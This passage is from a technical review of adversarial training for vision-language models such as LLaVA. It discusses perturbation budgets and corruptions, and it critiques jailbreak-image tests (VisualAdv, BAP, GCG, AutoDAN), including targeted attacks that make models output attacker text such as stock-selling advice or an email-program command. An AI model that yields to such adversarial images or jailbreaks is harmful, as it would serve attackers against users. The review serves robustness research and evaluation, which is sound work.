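However, more data does not always help. Chen, Min and colleagues prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) that, in some simple classification problems, adding data widens the gap between robust and ordinary models before narrowing it. Tsipras and colleagues saw the widening in practice. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, because the perturbed images acted as useful extra examples, but the ordinary model overtook the robust one as the number of images grew. Data quality also matters. Adversarial training on only the best tenth of CIFAR-10 gave higher clean accuracy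 than ordinary training on the same images (*Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, 2021).

The evidence suggests that robust VLM encoders lose less performance when they are trained on more data. In Malik and colleagues' tests, FARE, which was trained for robustness on ImageNet, scored 12.6 points below CLIP on COCO and 11.9 below on TextVQA. AdvXLCLIP-L, which was trained on far more data, scored only 1.0 and 3.9 points below CLIP. The training methods also differ, so data may not explain the whole gap. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that FARE's feature matching preserved clean performance better than training on category labels.

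No comparable evidence exists for the tuning stage, where most of Align+AT's captioning loss seems to have occurred. Neither team tried adversarial tuning on more than LLaVA's standard instruction data, or with clean images mixed in. Mixing in clean images might not prevent the loss, since clean accuracy in Tsipras and colleagues' image classifiers still declined when half of each training batch was clean.

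## Attacks larger than, or different from, those used in training

Adversarial training uses only perturbations within a set budget, so it does not train the model to handle images outside that budget. An attacker can exceed the developer's limit of 4/255 or make a different kind of change, such as putting a sticker over part of the picture. VLMs tuned at 4/255 kept some of their advantage in tests with larger perturbations, but there is almost no evidence on how they handle other kinds of change.

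### Why a budget promises nothing beyond itself

A defence can stop exactly where the budget stops. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found this in a classifier of handwritten digits. They trained it with a budget of 0.3 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Most of a digit image is black background, and the network's first layer learned filters of the form

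$$z = \max(0,\ \alpha(x - \varepsilon))$$

which output zero until the pixel value *x* exceeds the budget ε. An attacker who stays within the budget can't activate such a filter from a black pixel. The classifier kept 91.4% accuracy against these attacks.

Another test limited perturbations to an L2 size of 2, where L2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This limit lets an attacker change 25 of the image's 784 pixels by 0.4 each. Changing every pixel by 0.3, as training allowed, has an L2 size of 8.4. The attacker was therefore limited to a much smaller total change but could concentrate it in fewer pixels, and accuracy fell to 11.3%.

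Ordinary gradient attacks missed most of this weakness because the filter's output is flat below the threshold, so the gradient there is zero and doesn't indicate how to change the image. Tramèr and Boneh found the weakness with attacks that use only the classifier's decisions. A VLM can't use this particular trick because photographs rarely have a uniform black background, but the training objective would reward any similar one.

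### Untargeted attacks at twice the training budget

Malik and colleagues tuned Align+AT on image perturbations of up to 4/255 and attacked it with APGD-Ensemble at three perturbation sizes. The table shows its lead over Align, which has the same robust encoder but ordinary tuning.

| Attack budget | COCO (CIDEr) | VQAv2 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −7.5 | −4.7 |
| 2/255 | +3.9 | +2.6 |
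| 4/255 | +4.0 | +3.2 |
| 8/255 | +3.1 | +5.2 |

Align+AT still leads Align when perturbations are twice as large as those used in training. If the difference between the models changes at a constant rate from clean images to 2/255, Align+AT overtakes Align at about 1.3/255 on both datasets, well below the level at which a person would notice the perturbation.

Despite its lead of a few points, Align+AT is not safe at 8/255. Its COCO score fell from 112.8 on clean images to 56.2, and its TextVQA accuracy fell from 36.3% to 18.4%, a loss of about half on each. Its VQAv2 accuracy fell from 67.6% to 42.8%.

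Performance seems to decline gradually as attacks exceed the training budget. AdvXL-G, another of Malik and colleagues' robust encoders, was trained at 4/255. An ordinarily tuned LLaVA using this encoder scored 110.4 on clean COCO images, and 89.7, 76.6 and 47.1 under APGD-Ensemble at 2, 4 and 8/255. The score fell by about seven points per 1/255 between 4/255 and 8/255, much the same rate as between 2/255 and 4/255.

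For adversarial tuning, whether an attack exceeds the perturbation limit used in training may matter more. The next table shows how many points each model lost as the attack grew, based on Wang and colleagues' scores. Both models use the ΔCLIP encoder.

| | Lost between clean and 4/255 | Lost between 4/255 and 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, ordinary tuning | 20.0 | 23.7 |
| COCO, tuned at 4/255 | 12.2 | 24.6 |
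| VQAv2, ordinary tuning | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| VQAv2, tuned at 4/255 | 8.9 | 21.0 |

Tuning slowed the decline in performance within the perturbation budget used in training, but not beyond it. This suggests that the tuned model's lead at 8/255 is what remains of its lead at 4/255. The COCO results of Malik and colleagues fit this explanation, since the lead shrank by 0.9 points between the two budgets in both studies. In their VQAv2 results, however, the lead grew. Neither study's VQAv2 trend is firm, because each test used 500 questions.

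### Targeted attacks at up to 16/255

Adversarial tuning had its largest effect on targeted attacks with perturbations far larger than those used in training. Wang and colleagues ran targeted attacks at 4, 8 and 16/255, using six target texts and ten COCO images for each text, so every success rate below is based on 60 attempts. People judged whether the output contained the target text.

| LLaVA with | Success at 8/255 (%) | Success at 16/255 (%) | CIDEr at 4/255 | CIDEr at 8/255 | CIDEr at 16/255 |
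|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100 | 100 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| TeCoA | 0 | 26.7 | 65.2 | 54.5 | 21.9 |
| FARE | 1.7 | 65.0 | 80.4 | 57.9 | 8.0 |
| ΔCLIP, ordinary tuning | 1.7 | 55.0 | 121.1 | 103.5 | 18.3 |
| ΔCLIP, tuned at 4/255 | 0 | 20.0 | 113.3 | 91.3 | 41.2 |
| ΔCLIP, tuned at 8/255 | 0 | 3.3 | 107.8 | 94.5 | 37.0 |

The paper mainly compares the adversarially tuned models with FARE and TeCoA, but ΔCLIP with ordinary tuning is a fairer baseline. The targeted attack succeeded in 33 of 60 attempts against that baseline, 12 after adversarial tuning at 4/255, and 2 after adversarial tuning at 8/255. At this attack size, the robust encoder alone did little better than FARE, and adversarial tuning accounted for most of the improvement. Against untargeted attacks, however, nearly all of the improvement comes from the encoder.

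Sixty attempts provide less evidence than the number suggests, because the result depends heavily on the target text. With ordinary tuning, ΔCLIP's model wrote "Sell your stocks" for all ten images but never wrote the target that imitates a command to an email program. The tuned models never wrote that command either. Six other target texts could have given quite different averages, although the drop from 33 successes to 12 is hard to explain by chance alone.

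A longer search might also succeed more often. Wang and colleagues ran 5,000 steps of APGD and found that FARE resisted 59 of 60 attacks at 8/255. Malik and colleagues ran 10,000 steps on 25 images with three target texts, and most attacks on FARE succeeded at the same budget. Their version of FARE takes larger images, which gives the attacker more pixels to change, so the extra steps may not be the only reason for the difference. Align and Align+AT resisted the attacks in that test, but it stopped at 8/255, so the 3.3% at 16/255 rests on one test.

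Both adversarially tuned models wrote worse captions than the ordinarily tuned one under attacks at 4/255 and 8/255, but better ones at 16/255. The reversal is partly because a caption that consists of the attacker's text scores close to zero. But for the email command, which none of the three models ever wrote, the captions scored 41.7 with ordinary tuning, 57.2 after tuning at 4/255 and 42.1 after tuning at 8/255.

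The tuned models' captions were better but still poor. At 16/255 the models scored about 40, roughly a third of their score on clean images. Attacks had a fairly low success rate against TeCoA, but its captions were also poor, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it resists the attacks by relying less on the image.

### When the perturbation becomes writing

The perturbations also look different as the model becomes more robust. Against the ordinary CLIP model, they look like faint noise even with a large budget. When Wang and colleagues attacked the tuned models at 16/255 with the target "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing", parts of those words seemed to appear in the picture. The attack only follows the gradient and isn't designed to produce letters, so drawing the words was apparently the best way it found to make the model write them.

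An attacker can erase or create a contrast of up to twice the budget by lightening some pixels and darkening others. On an evenly lit road or sky, a budget of 16/255 allows letters 32 levels darker than their surroundings, which most people could read. At 4/255, the difference is only eight levels.

FARE may have shown a milder form of the same effect. At 8/255, with the same target, it captioned a photograph of a parked motorcycle as a "Sellwood sign" at the side of the road.

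An attacker who has to write visible words in the image loses the advantage of an invisible attack, because a person who checks the image may notice them, though an automated system would not. Training on small pixel perturbations may never fix a model's tendency to repeat whatever it reads in a picture. Wang and colleagues suggest adding images with misleading written text to the training data, but they have not tried it.

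### Other ways of searching within the budget

A model might resist APGD only because it disrupts that particular search. Malik and colleagues therefore also attacked Align+AT with two methods that search differently. The C&W attack, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced in 2017, originally looked for the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's answer. It minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta)$$

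where *f* is positive until the answer changes and *c* sets how much that matters against the size of the perturbation. The smooth version, sC&W, makes the perturbation follow the structure of the image, so that flat areas stay flat and most of the change falls on edges and texture.

Align+AT did about as well against both attacks as against APGD, which is some evidence that its robustness does not depend on how one attack searches for perturbations. This evidence is weaker because the comparison averages clean and attacked scores, which halves any gap between attacks. For example, Align+AT's COCO scores at 8/255 were 84.1 under plain APGD and 56.2 under APGD-Ensemble, a gap of 28 points. Averaging each with the clean score of 112.8 reduces the gap to 14. The same averaging could obscure the difference if C&W were a stronger attack than APGD.

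Both attacks also stayed within 8/255. They searched the same set of allowed images in a different way, so the result provides little evidence about other kinds of perturbations.

Malik and colleagues tested perturbations of up to 16/255 with a black-box attack, which alters an image in 50 steps of 1/255 to fool five other vision models at once. They used GPT-4 to check whether LLaVA's descriptions of 100 images named the main object. LLaVA named it 10 to 12 percentage points more often with their robustly pre-trained encoders than with the best earlier robust encoder. This is evidence only for the encoders, because these models had ordinary, non-adversarial tuning.

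### Fog, blur and low contrast

Photographs also suffer changes that no attacker chose. Malik and colleagues tested 15 common corruptions, each at five levels of severity, again on robust encoders with ordinary tuning. They measured how much of its score a model loses between the mildest level, $S_1$, and the most severe, $S_5$:

$$\text{drop} = \frac{S_1 - S_5}{S_1} \times 100$$

The table gives the drop in COCO captioning scores for seven of the corruptions, in per cent.

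| Corruption | Ordinary CLIP | FARE | AdvXLCLIP-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 31.2 | 94.0 | 94.9 |
| Fog | 14.5 | 84.3 | 60.8 |
| Motion blur | 21.6 | 61.4 | 47.0 |
| Snow | 13.6 | 50.2 | 22.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 33.9 | 55.7 | 31.2 |
| Glass blur | 58.9 | 70.1 | 51.8 |
| JPEG compression | 10.7 | 7.7 | 3.0 |

Malik and colleagues stress that their encoders hold up better than earlier robust ones, and AdvXLCLIP-L does so for almost every corruption except low contrast. However, ordinary CLIP lost less performance than AdvXLCLIP-L on ten of the 15 corruptions in captioning, though one of the ten was practically a tie. The two were closer in question answering, where CLIP lost less on eight corruptions in VQAv2 and six in OKVQA, but CLIP lost clearly less on contrast and fog in both.

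Low contrast almost completely ruined the robust encoder's captions, probably because training at 4/255 teaches an encoder to disregard differences of up to eight levels. If a severe loss of contrast shrinks every difference to a twentieth, black letters that were 200 levels darker than the paper become only ten levels darker. That is barely above what the encoder has learned to ignore, and fainter details fall below it. Fog has a similar effect. JPEG compression and random noise mostly add or remove fine patterns, which a robust encoder already discounts.

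This explanation is a conjecture, but the drop matters to anyone who runs a VLM on outdoor cameras, where fog is far more common than an attack. Malik and colleagues did not run the corruption test on Align+AT, and no result shows how end-to-end tuning on perturbed images would affect the drop. It could make the problem worse by teaching the later layers to ignore faint features too, or the language model could learn to work with less visual information.

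The measure has a flaw too. It starts from the mildest corruption, so it leaves out whatever that corruption already cost.

### Changes of a different kind

Robustness to one kind of attack can unavoidably conflict with robustness to another. Tramèr and Boneh proved this for the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and 900 faint ones. They compared an attacker who can change every feature a little with one whose total change is limited (an L1 budget). An L1 budget of 2 is enough to turn the strong feature from +1 to −1.

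| The classifier uses | Every feature can change by 0.2 | Total change of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The strong feature only | 95% | 0% |
| The average of the faint features | 0.1% | 99.8% |

The classifier in the top row, which adversarial training favours, has no defence against a concentrated change. Combining the features does not help. If an attacker reverses the strong feature of an example labelled +1, it looks exactly like an example labelled −1 whose faint features have been reversed, so any classifier must get one of them wrong. Averaged over the two attacks, no classifier can have an error rate below 50%, the same rate as always giving one label.

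Real images are less extreme, but Tramèr and Boneh found the same conflict on CIFAR-10. They trained some classifiers on perturbations of up to 4/255 per value and others on an L1 budget of 2,000 levels. The L1 budget is about a sixth of the total change that 4/255 allows across a CIFAR-10 image, but the attacker could concentrate it on as few as eight values. They also tried rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to three pixels. The table gives accuracy when the attacker can pick the most damaging option for each image.

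| Trained against | 4/255 only | 4/255 or L1 | 4/255 or rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 71.0% | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| L1 | 53.4% | 53.1% | – |
| 4/255 and L1 | – | 61.1% | – |
| 4/255, rotation and shift | – | – | 65.7% |

Training at 4/255 gave little protection against L1 changes, while training against L1 changes gave a fair amount of protection at 4/255. For larger photographs, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) similarly found that defences trained with a limit per pixel value failed to generalise to different attacks, and that training with an L2 budget gave more protection. All the VLM recipes described so far limit the change per pixel value, so training with an L2 budget is an obvious experiment, but their developers have not reported it.

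Training on two kinds of change recovered much of the loss, but an attacker can also combine them. A smaller rotation with weaker noise lowered the accuracy of the classifier in the bottom row from 65.7% to 56.0%. Each added kind of change also requires more compute. With LoRA and three attack steps, an update to a VLM takes about as much compute as eight forward passes, and a second three-step attack would raise that to about 14. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) introduced a later method that merges the attacks into a single search, which picks the most damaging type of step each time.

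Visible patches may be the most practical threat of this kind, because an attacker can print one and stick it on an object. A 42-by-42-pixel patch aligned with CLIP's grid covers nine of its 576 squares, or 1.6% of the image. The attacker can change any pixel value by up to 255 levels, but only inside the patch. A model trained to withstand changes of up to 4/255 across the whole image has not been trained on images like this.

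*Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) perturbs a few small regions of an image using only the model's text output, without access to its weights or probabilities. The paper tests the attack on BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, none of which had adversarial training. It argues that altering a few regions can disturb an image less than adding noise to all of it, even though each altered region is easier to see.

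Neither Wang and colleagues nor Malik and colleagues tested their end-to-end trained models against patches, L1 or L2 budgets, rotations, or unlimited changes, and no one else appears to have published such tests. The largest budget for Align+AT, used in a test of jailbreak images, still limited the change to 128/255 per pixel value. A developer who expects stickers or rotated images would have to test the model against them before relying on it.

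## Tests against jailbreak images

Most of the results so far measure how well a model describes an attacked image or answers questions about it. A jailbreak test measures how often the model complies with a harmful request when the attacker has chosen the image. Researchers have published few such tests on VLMs trained end to end, and the published ones omit important details.

### What each kind of training can achieve

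Let $r_0$ be the share of harmful requests that a model complies with when the image is clean, and $r_\varepsilon$ the share when the attacker can use the worst image within a budget of ε. The attacker can always leave the image alone, so

$$r_0 \le r_\varepsilon$$

Correct-answer training teaches the model to respond to a perturbed image as it would to the clean one. If it worked perfectly, $r_\varepsilon$ would fall to $r_0$ and no further, because the training only restores refusals the model already gives on clean images. Refusal training can lower $r_0$ too, but the model may then refuse harmless requests as well. Here is an invented example with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests:

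| | Harmful requests refused, clean image | Harmful requests refused, attacked image | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 | 20 | 2 |
| Perfect correct-answer training | 70 | 70 | 2 |
| Good refusal training | 98 | 95 | 4 |
| A model that refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The useless model in the last row has the lowest attack success rate, so that rate means little without a count of wrongful refusals.

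Correct-answer training may not even reach its limit, because LLaVA's instruction data consists of ordinary questions and conversations, and any robustness the model learns from them may not carry over to harmful requests. Fine-tuning on this data can also shift $r_0$ in either direction, because it may weaken or strengthen the model's tendency to refuse.

### Toxic replies from Align and Align+AT

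Malik and colleagues tested this carry-over on models with no jailbreak training. They used VisualAdv, a white-box attack that, according to Weng and colleagues, optimises a single pattern for all harmful requests. The perturbation budgets were 16/255, 64/255 and 128/255, which are 4, 16 and 32 times the budget used to tune Align+AT.

Each model received the attacked images together with about 1,200 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text that tends to draw offensive continuations. A classifier called Detoxify scored every reply from 0 to 1 on six attributes, such as obscenity, insult and threat. A reply counted as toxic if any score exceeded 0.5. The table gives the number of toxic replies. Sim-CLIP is an encoder-only method similar to FARE.

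| LLaVA with | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| Robust encoder, ordinary tuning (Align) | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| Robust encoder, adversarial tuning (Align+AT) | 196 | 252 | 261 |

The robust encoder accounts for 92% to 96% of the reduction in toxic replies, about the same as its share of the improvement in captioning under attack. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the encoder removed 356 toxic replies and adversarial tuning removed another 21. At the two larger budgets, tuning removed another 20 and 10.

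It is doubtful whether the tuning had any effect here. If the prompts were independent, the standard error of the difference between two counts of about 200 would be roughly 18 replies. Align+AT did better at all three budgets, which is mildly encouraging, but the three comparisons use the same prompts and two models.

The counts for ordinary CLIP show a larger source of error. Every image allowed at 16/255 is also allowed at 64/255, so an attacker with the larger budget can do at least as well by reusing the image found with the smaller one. Yet toxic replies fell from 573 at 16/255 to 503 at 64/255. Apart from any random variation in the model's output, the search at 64/255 therefore missed an image that would have drawn about 70 more toxic replies, a difference several times the effect of adversarial tuning. One reason may be that the search raises the probability of harmful text, not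 the Detoxify score.

The experiment also has no clean-image baseline. In a similar test by Wang, Zuo and colleagues, who trained models on noisy images, 57.7% of LLaVA-1.5's replies were toxic when the images were clean. In this experiment, the undefended model gave toxic replies to about 48% of the prompts when attacked at 16/255. The settings may differ, but the comparison suggests the prompts alone could produce many of the toxic replies.

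How to interpret the 21-reply difference depends on that missing baseline. If Align and Align+AT would both give 150 toxic replies on clean images, the attack added 67 for Align and 46 for Align+AT, so tuning removed almost a third of the attack's effect. But if Align+AT would also give 21 fewer toxic replies than Align on clean images, tuning made the model less toxic in general but no more robust to the attack.

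Detoxify detects offensive language, which is only part of what a jailbreak can produce. Of Align+AT's 196 toxic replies at 16/255, it rated 149 as obscene and five as threats. It would probably not rate calmly worded instructions for making a weapon as toxic. The results are therefore good evidence that a robust encoder reduces abusive replies, but weak evidence about whether it reduces dangerous help.

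With a budget of 128/255, FARE gave more toxic replies than ordinary CLIP, while Align's count was almost the same as at 64/255. This budget lets a mid-grey pixel take almost any value, so an attacker who starts from a grey image can turn it into nearly any picture, including one with legible writing. Align's count may have held steady because images have little influence on its replies to these prompts, or because the search stalled. Several longer searches from different starting points could reveal a stall.

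*Robust-LLaVA* (2025) describes the same test in almost the same words, using two models with large robust encoders and no end-to-end adversarial training. Both gave fewer toxic replies than the baselines at every perturbation budget. This supports the conclusion that most of the benefit comes from the encoder, although any weaknesses in the protocol would affect both papers' results.

### ProEAT on two jailbreak benchmarks

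ProEAT trains the model to refuse harmful requests accompanied by attacked images and text. Lu and colleagues tested it on two public benchmarks. One of them, JailBreakV-28K, has 20,000 text jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request with logical argument, persuasion or a template. Its other 8,000 jailbreaks are image-based and use FigStep's typeset words or pictures related to the request. The table shows attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5.

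| Defence | Logic | Persuasion | Template | FigStep | Related images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.452 |
| FARE-style encoder | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.438 |
| VLGuard | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.112 |
| ProEAT | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.054 |

The last column is the unweighted average of the rates for the five attack types, although Lu and colleagues call it a weighted rate. ProEAT also lowered this average from 0.266 to 0.002 for Bunny and from 0.434 to 0.068 for mPLUG-Owl2.

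VLGuard, the most informative comparison, fine-tunes the model on safe and unsafe questions with suitable answers and uses no adversarial images. ProEAT's average is about half of VLGuard's, but its whole lead comes from templates, a text attack. Over the other four types, VLGuard averages 0.015 and ProEAT 0.048. ProEAT did worse than VLGuard on one of the two image-based types and equally well on the other. Training on adversarial images therefore gave ProEAT no visible advantage over ordinary safety tuning on this benchmark's image attacks.

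The rates for single attack types are also unstable, since the paper's other results for the same kind of training differ widely on FigStep and related images, although their average, 0.07, is close to the 0.054 in the main results. The large fall from 0.452 looks reliable, but the ranking of defences on any one attack type does not.

MM-SafetyBench covers 13 kinds of harm. In each test, an AI-generated image contains the harmful keywords of a request, and the accompanying question looks harmless on its own. ProEAT lowered LLaVA's average attack success rate on this benchmark from 0.29 to 0.01. The rate fell from 0.65 to zero for requests about illegal activity and from 0.68 to zero for malware. VLGuard's average was 0.00. The published rates are all consistent with 60 questions per category. If that was the number used, ProEAT's 0.01 amounts to seven successes in 780 questions, too few to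 distinguish the two methods with any confidence.

ProEAT's success here is a little surprising, since it trains on requests whose text is already harmful. Perhaps the model learned to recognise harmful content wherever it appears, or it may have learned to refuse the benchmark's style of question. Asking the same questions about harmless pictures would distinguish these explanations, because a model that bases its refusals on the picture's content should then answer.

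Neither benchmark is a good test of resistance to pixel attacks, because the prompts, typeset words and generated pictures are fixed in advance and nobody adjusts their pixels to fool the model under test. VLGuard's near-perfect scores on the image attacks show that a model can do well without having seen an adversarial perturbation. The FARE-style encoder, which resists small perturbations, barely lowered LLaVA's average on JailBreakV-28K. Good scores are still valuable because far more people can type a jailbreak prompt than can optimise an image.

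### The adaptive BAP test

The more relevant evidence for ProEAT is a test with BAP, an attack that changes both the image and the text. Lu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence. BAP succeeded in 68 of 100 attempts against the original LLaVA and in two of 100 after training. Training also reduced the success rates of two text attacks: GCG's fell from 98% to 8%, and AutoDAN's, another automated way to write jailbreak prompts, fell from 100% to 8%.

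Chance cannot explain differences this large. Two successes in 100 attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 7% for the true rate, far below 68%. The strength of the attack is uncertain, however, because the paper doesn't give its perturbation budget or number of steps.

*Defense-to-Attack* (2025) runs its own image attack for 5,000 steps of PGD at 32/255 and attributes these settings to earlier papers, including the one that introduced BAP, which suggests they are common. A test at these settings would be demanding, since the budget is four times the 8/255 used to train ProEAT, but it is unknown whether Lu and colleagues used them.

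It is also unclear whether the attacker had access to the trained weights. The paper's general threat model gives the attacker only a public interface to the model, while the test assumes full awareness of the defence. An attacker can know how a defence works without having the weights needed to compute gradients. If the attacker lacked the weights, the images may have been optimised against the original LLaVA and then shown to the trained one.

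In the transfer tests by Malik and colleagues, images optimised against ordinary CLIP barely affected the FARE version of LLaVA, but images optimised against the FARE version itself, at the same 8/255 budget, lowered its COCO score to 19.1. The first test alone would have made FARE look almost immune. ProEAT keeps the original image encoder, so images optimised against the original model might work better against it than they did against FARE. However, ProEAT also changes the projector and the language model, which could make those images less effective.

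The 2% may also overstate the model's protection against new requests. All 520 of ProEAT's harmful training requests came from the AdvBench dataset, and *Defense-to-Attack* follows earlier work in drawing 100 test prompts at random from the same dataset. Lu and colleagues do not say where the requests in the BAP test came from. If they also came from AdvBench, the model had probably been trained to refuse those same requests.

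Even at face value, 2% is not the worst case for an attacker who controls both image and text. Such an attacker could leave the image alone and use GCG's text, which succeeded 8% of the time. If the three tests used the same requests, the true rate for a combined attack is therefore at least 8%. An attacker can also try again. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be

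$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{50} \approx 64\%$$

The real figure is probably lower, because successes tend to cluster on the same few requests.

The results for ADPO, the refusal method of Weng and colleagues, are similarly inconsistent. On the undefended LLaVA-1.5, using a separate image for each request succeeded more often than using one shared image, as one would expect. After ADPO, the order reversed, and separate images succeeded 0.5% of the time while the shared image succeeded 5.0% of the time.

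An attacker who wants an image for one request could use the shared image. If both attacks had the same budget, the true rate for separate images must therefore be at least 5.0%, not the measured 0.5%. The training probably made successful images harder to find without eliminating them all. ADPO still lowered both rates a great deal.

### What a convincing test needs

These problems suggest what researchers should do when they test a trained VLM against jailbreak images:

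- Compute gradients through the final model, including the trained projector, the trained language model and any step that cleans the image. Images optimised against an earlier version can miss weaknesses that the training left or created.
- Run thousands of steps from several starting points, and count a request as broken if any run succeeds. A short search can make even an undefended model look fairly safe, as Schlarmann and colleagues' 500-step attacks did.
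- Test several budgets, from the one used in training to one that allows almost any image. The success rate should never fall as the budget grows. If it stays low when the attacker can change nearly everything, the search itself needs checking.
- Use a judge of harm that people have checked on a sample of replies from the trained model. A judge may recognise open compliance but miss a reply that begins with a refusal and then helps anyway.
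- Report how often the model complies when the image is clean, so that readers can tell a robust model from one that refuses more in general.
- Count wrongful refusals on harmless questions, with both clean and attacked images. Attacked images matter most for ProEAT, which may have taught the model to refuse whenever it detects a perturbation.

Neither of the main tests meets all of these conditions.

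| | Align+AT, toxicity test | ProEAT, BAP test |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients through the trained model | Yes | Not stated |
| Steps and starting points | Not stated | Not stated |
| Budgets | 16, 64 and 128/255 | Not stated |
| Judge | Classifier of offensive language | Classifier based on LLaVA |
| Rate on clean images | Not reported | Not reported |
| Wrongful refusals | Not counted | Indirect evidence from 60 ordinary questions |

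The Align+AT test used a more rigorous attack, which was white-box and run at three perturbation budgets. It did not include 4/255 or 8/255, the budgets at which adversarial tuning had its clearest effect on ordinary questions and a person would be least likely to notice the perturbation.

ProEAT's test is closer to what developers of deployed models worry about, because it measures compliance with harmful requests rather than rude language. Its judge should be adequate for the original model, since it flagged all 100 AutoDAN replies, assuming the same classifier scored this test. Replies from the trained model may be harder to classify because they can mix refusal with help.

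Lu and colleagues argue that VLGuard's training damages the model's ability to relate images to text, but they leave VLGuard out of their comparison of accuracy on ordinary questions, which is the check on wrongful refusals. VLGuard's near-zero attack success rates could therefore come with more or fewer wrongful refusals than ProEAT's.

The compute needed for a proper test may explain some of these gaps. Attacking 100 requests from five starting points, with 5,000 steps each, would take about five million forward passes for a single perturbation budget, roughly as much compute as all of Align+AT's adversarial tuning. Testing a shared image takes far less compute because one search covers all the requests, but it was the weaker attack on the undefended LLaVA.
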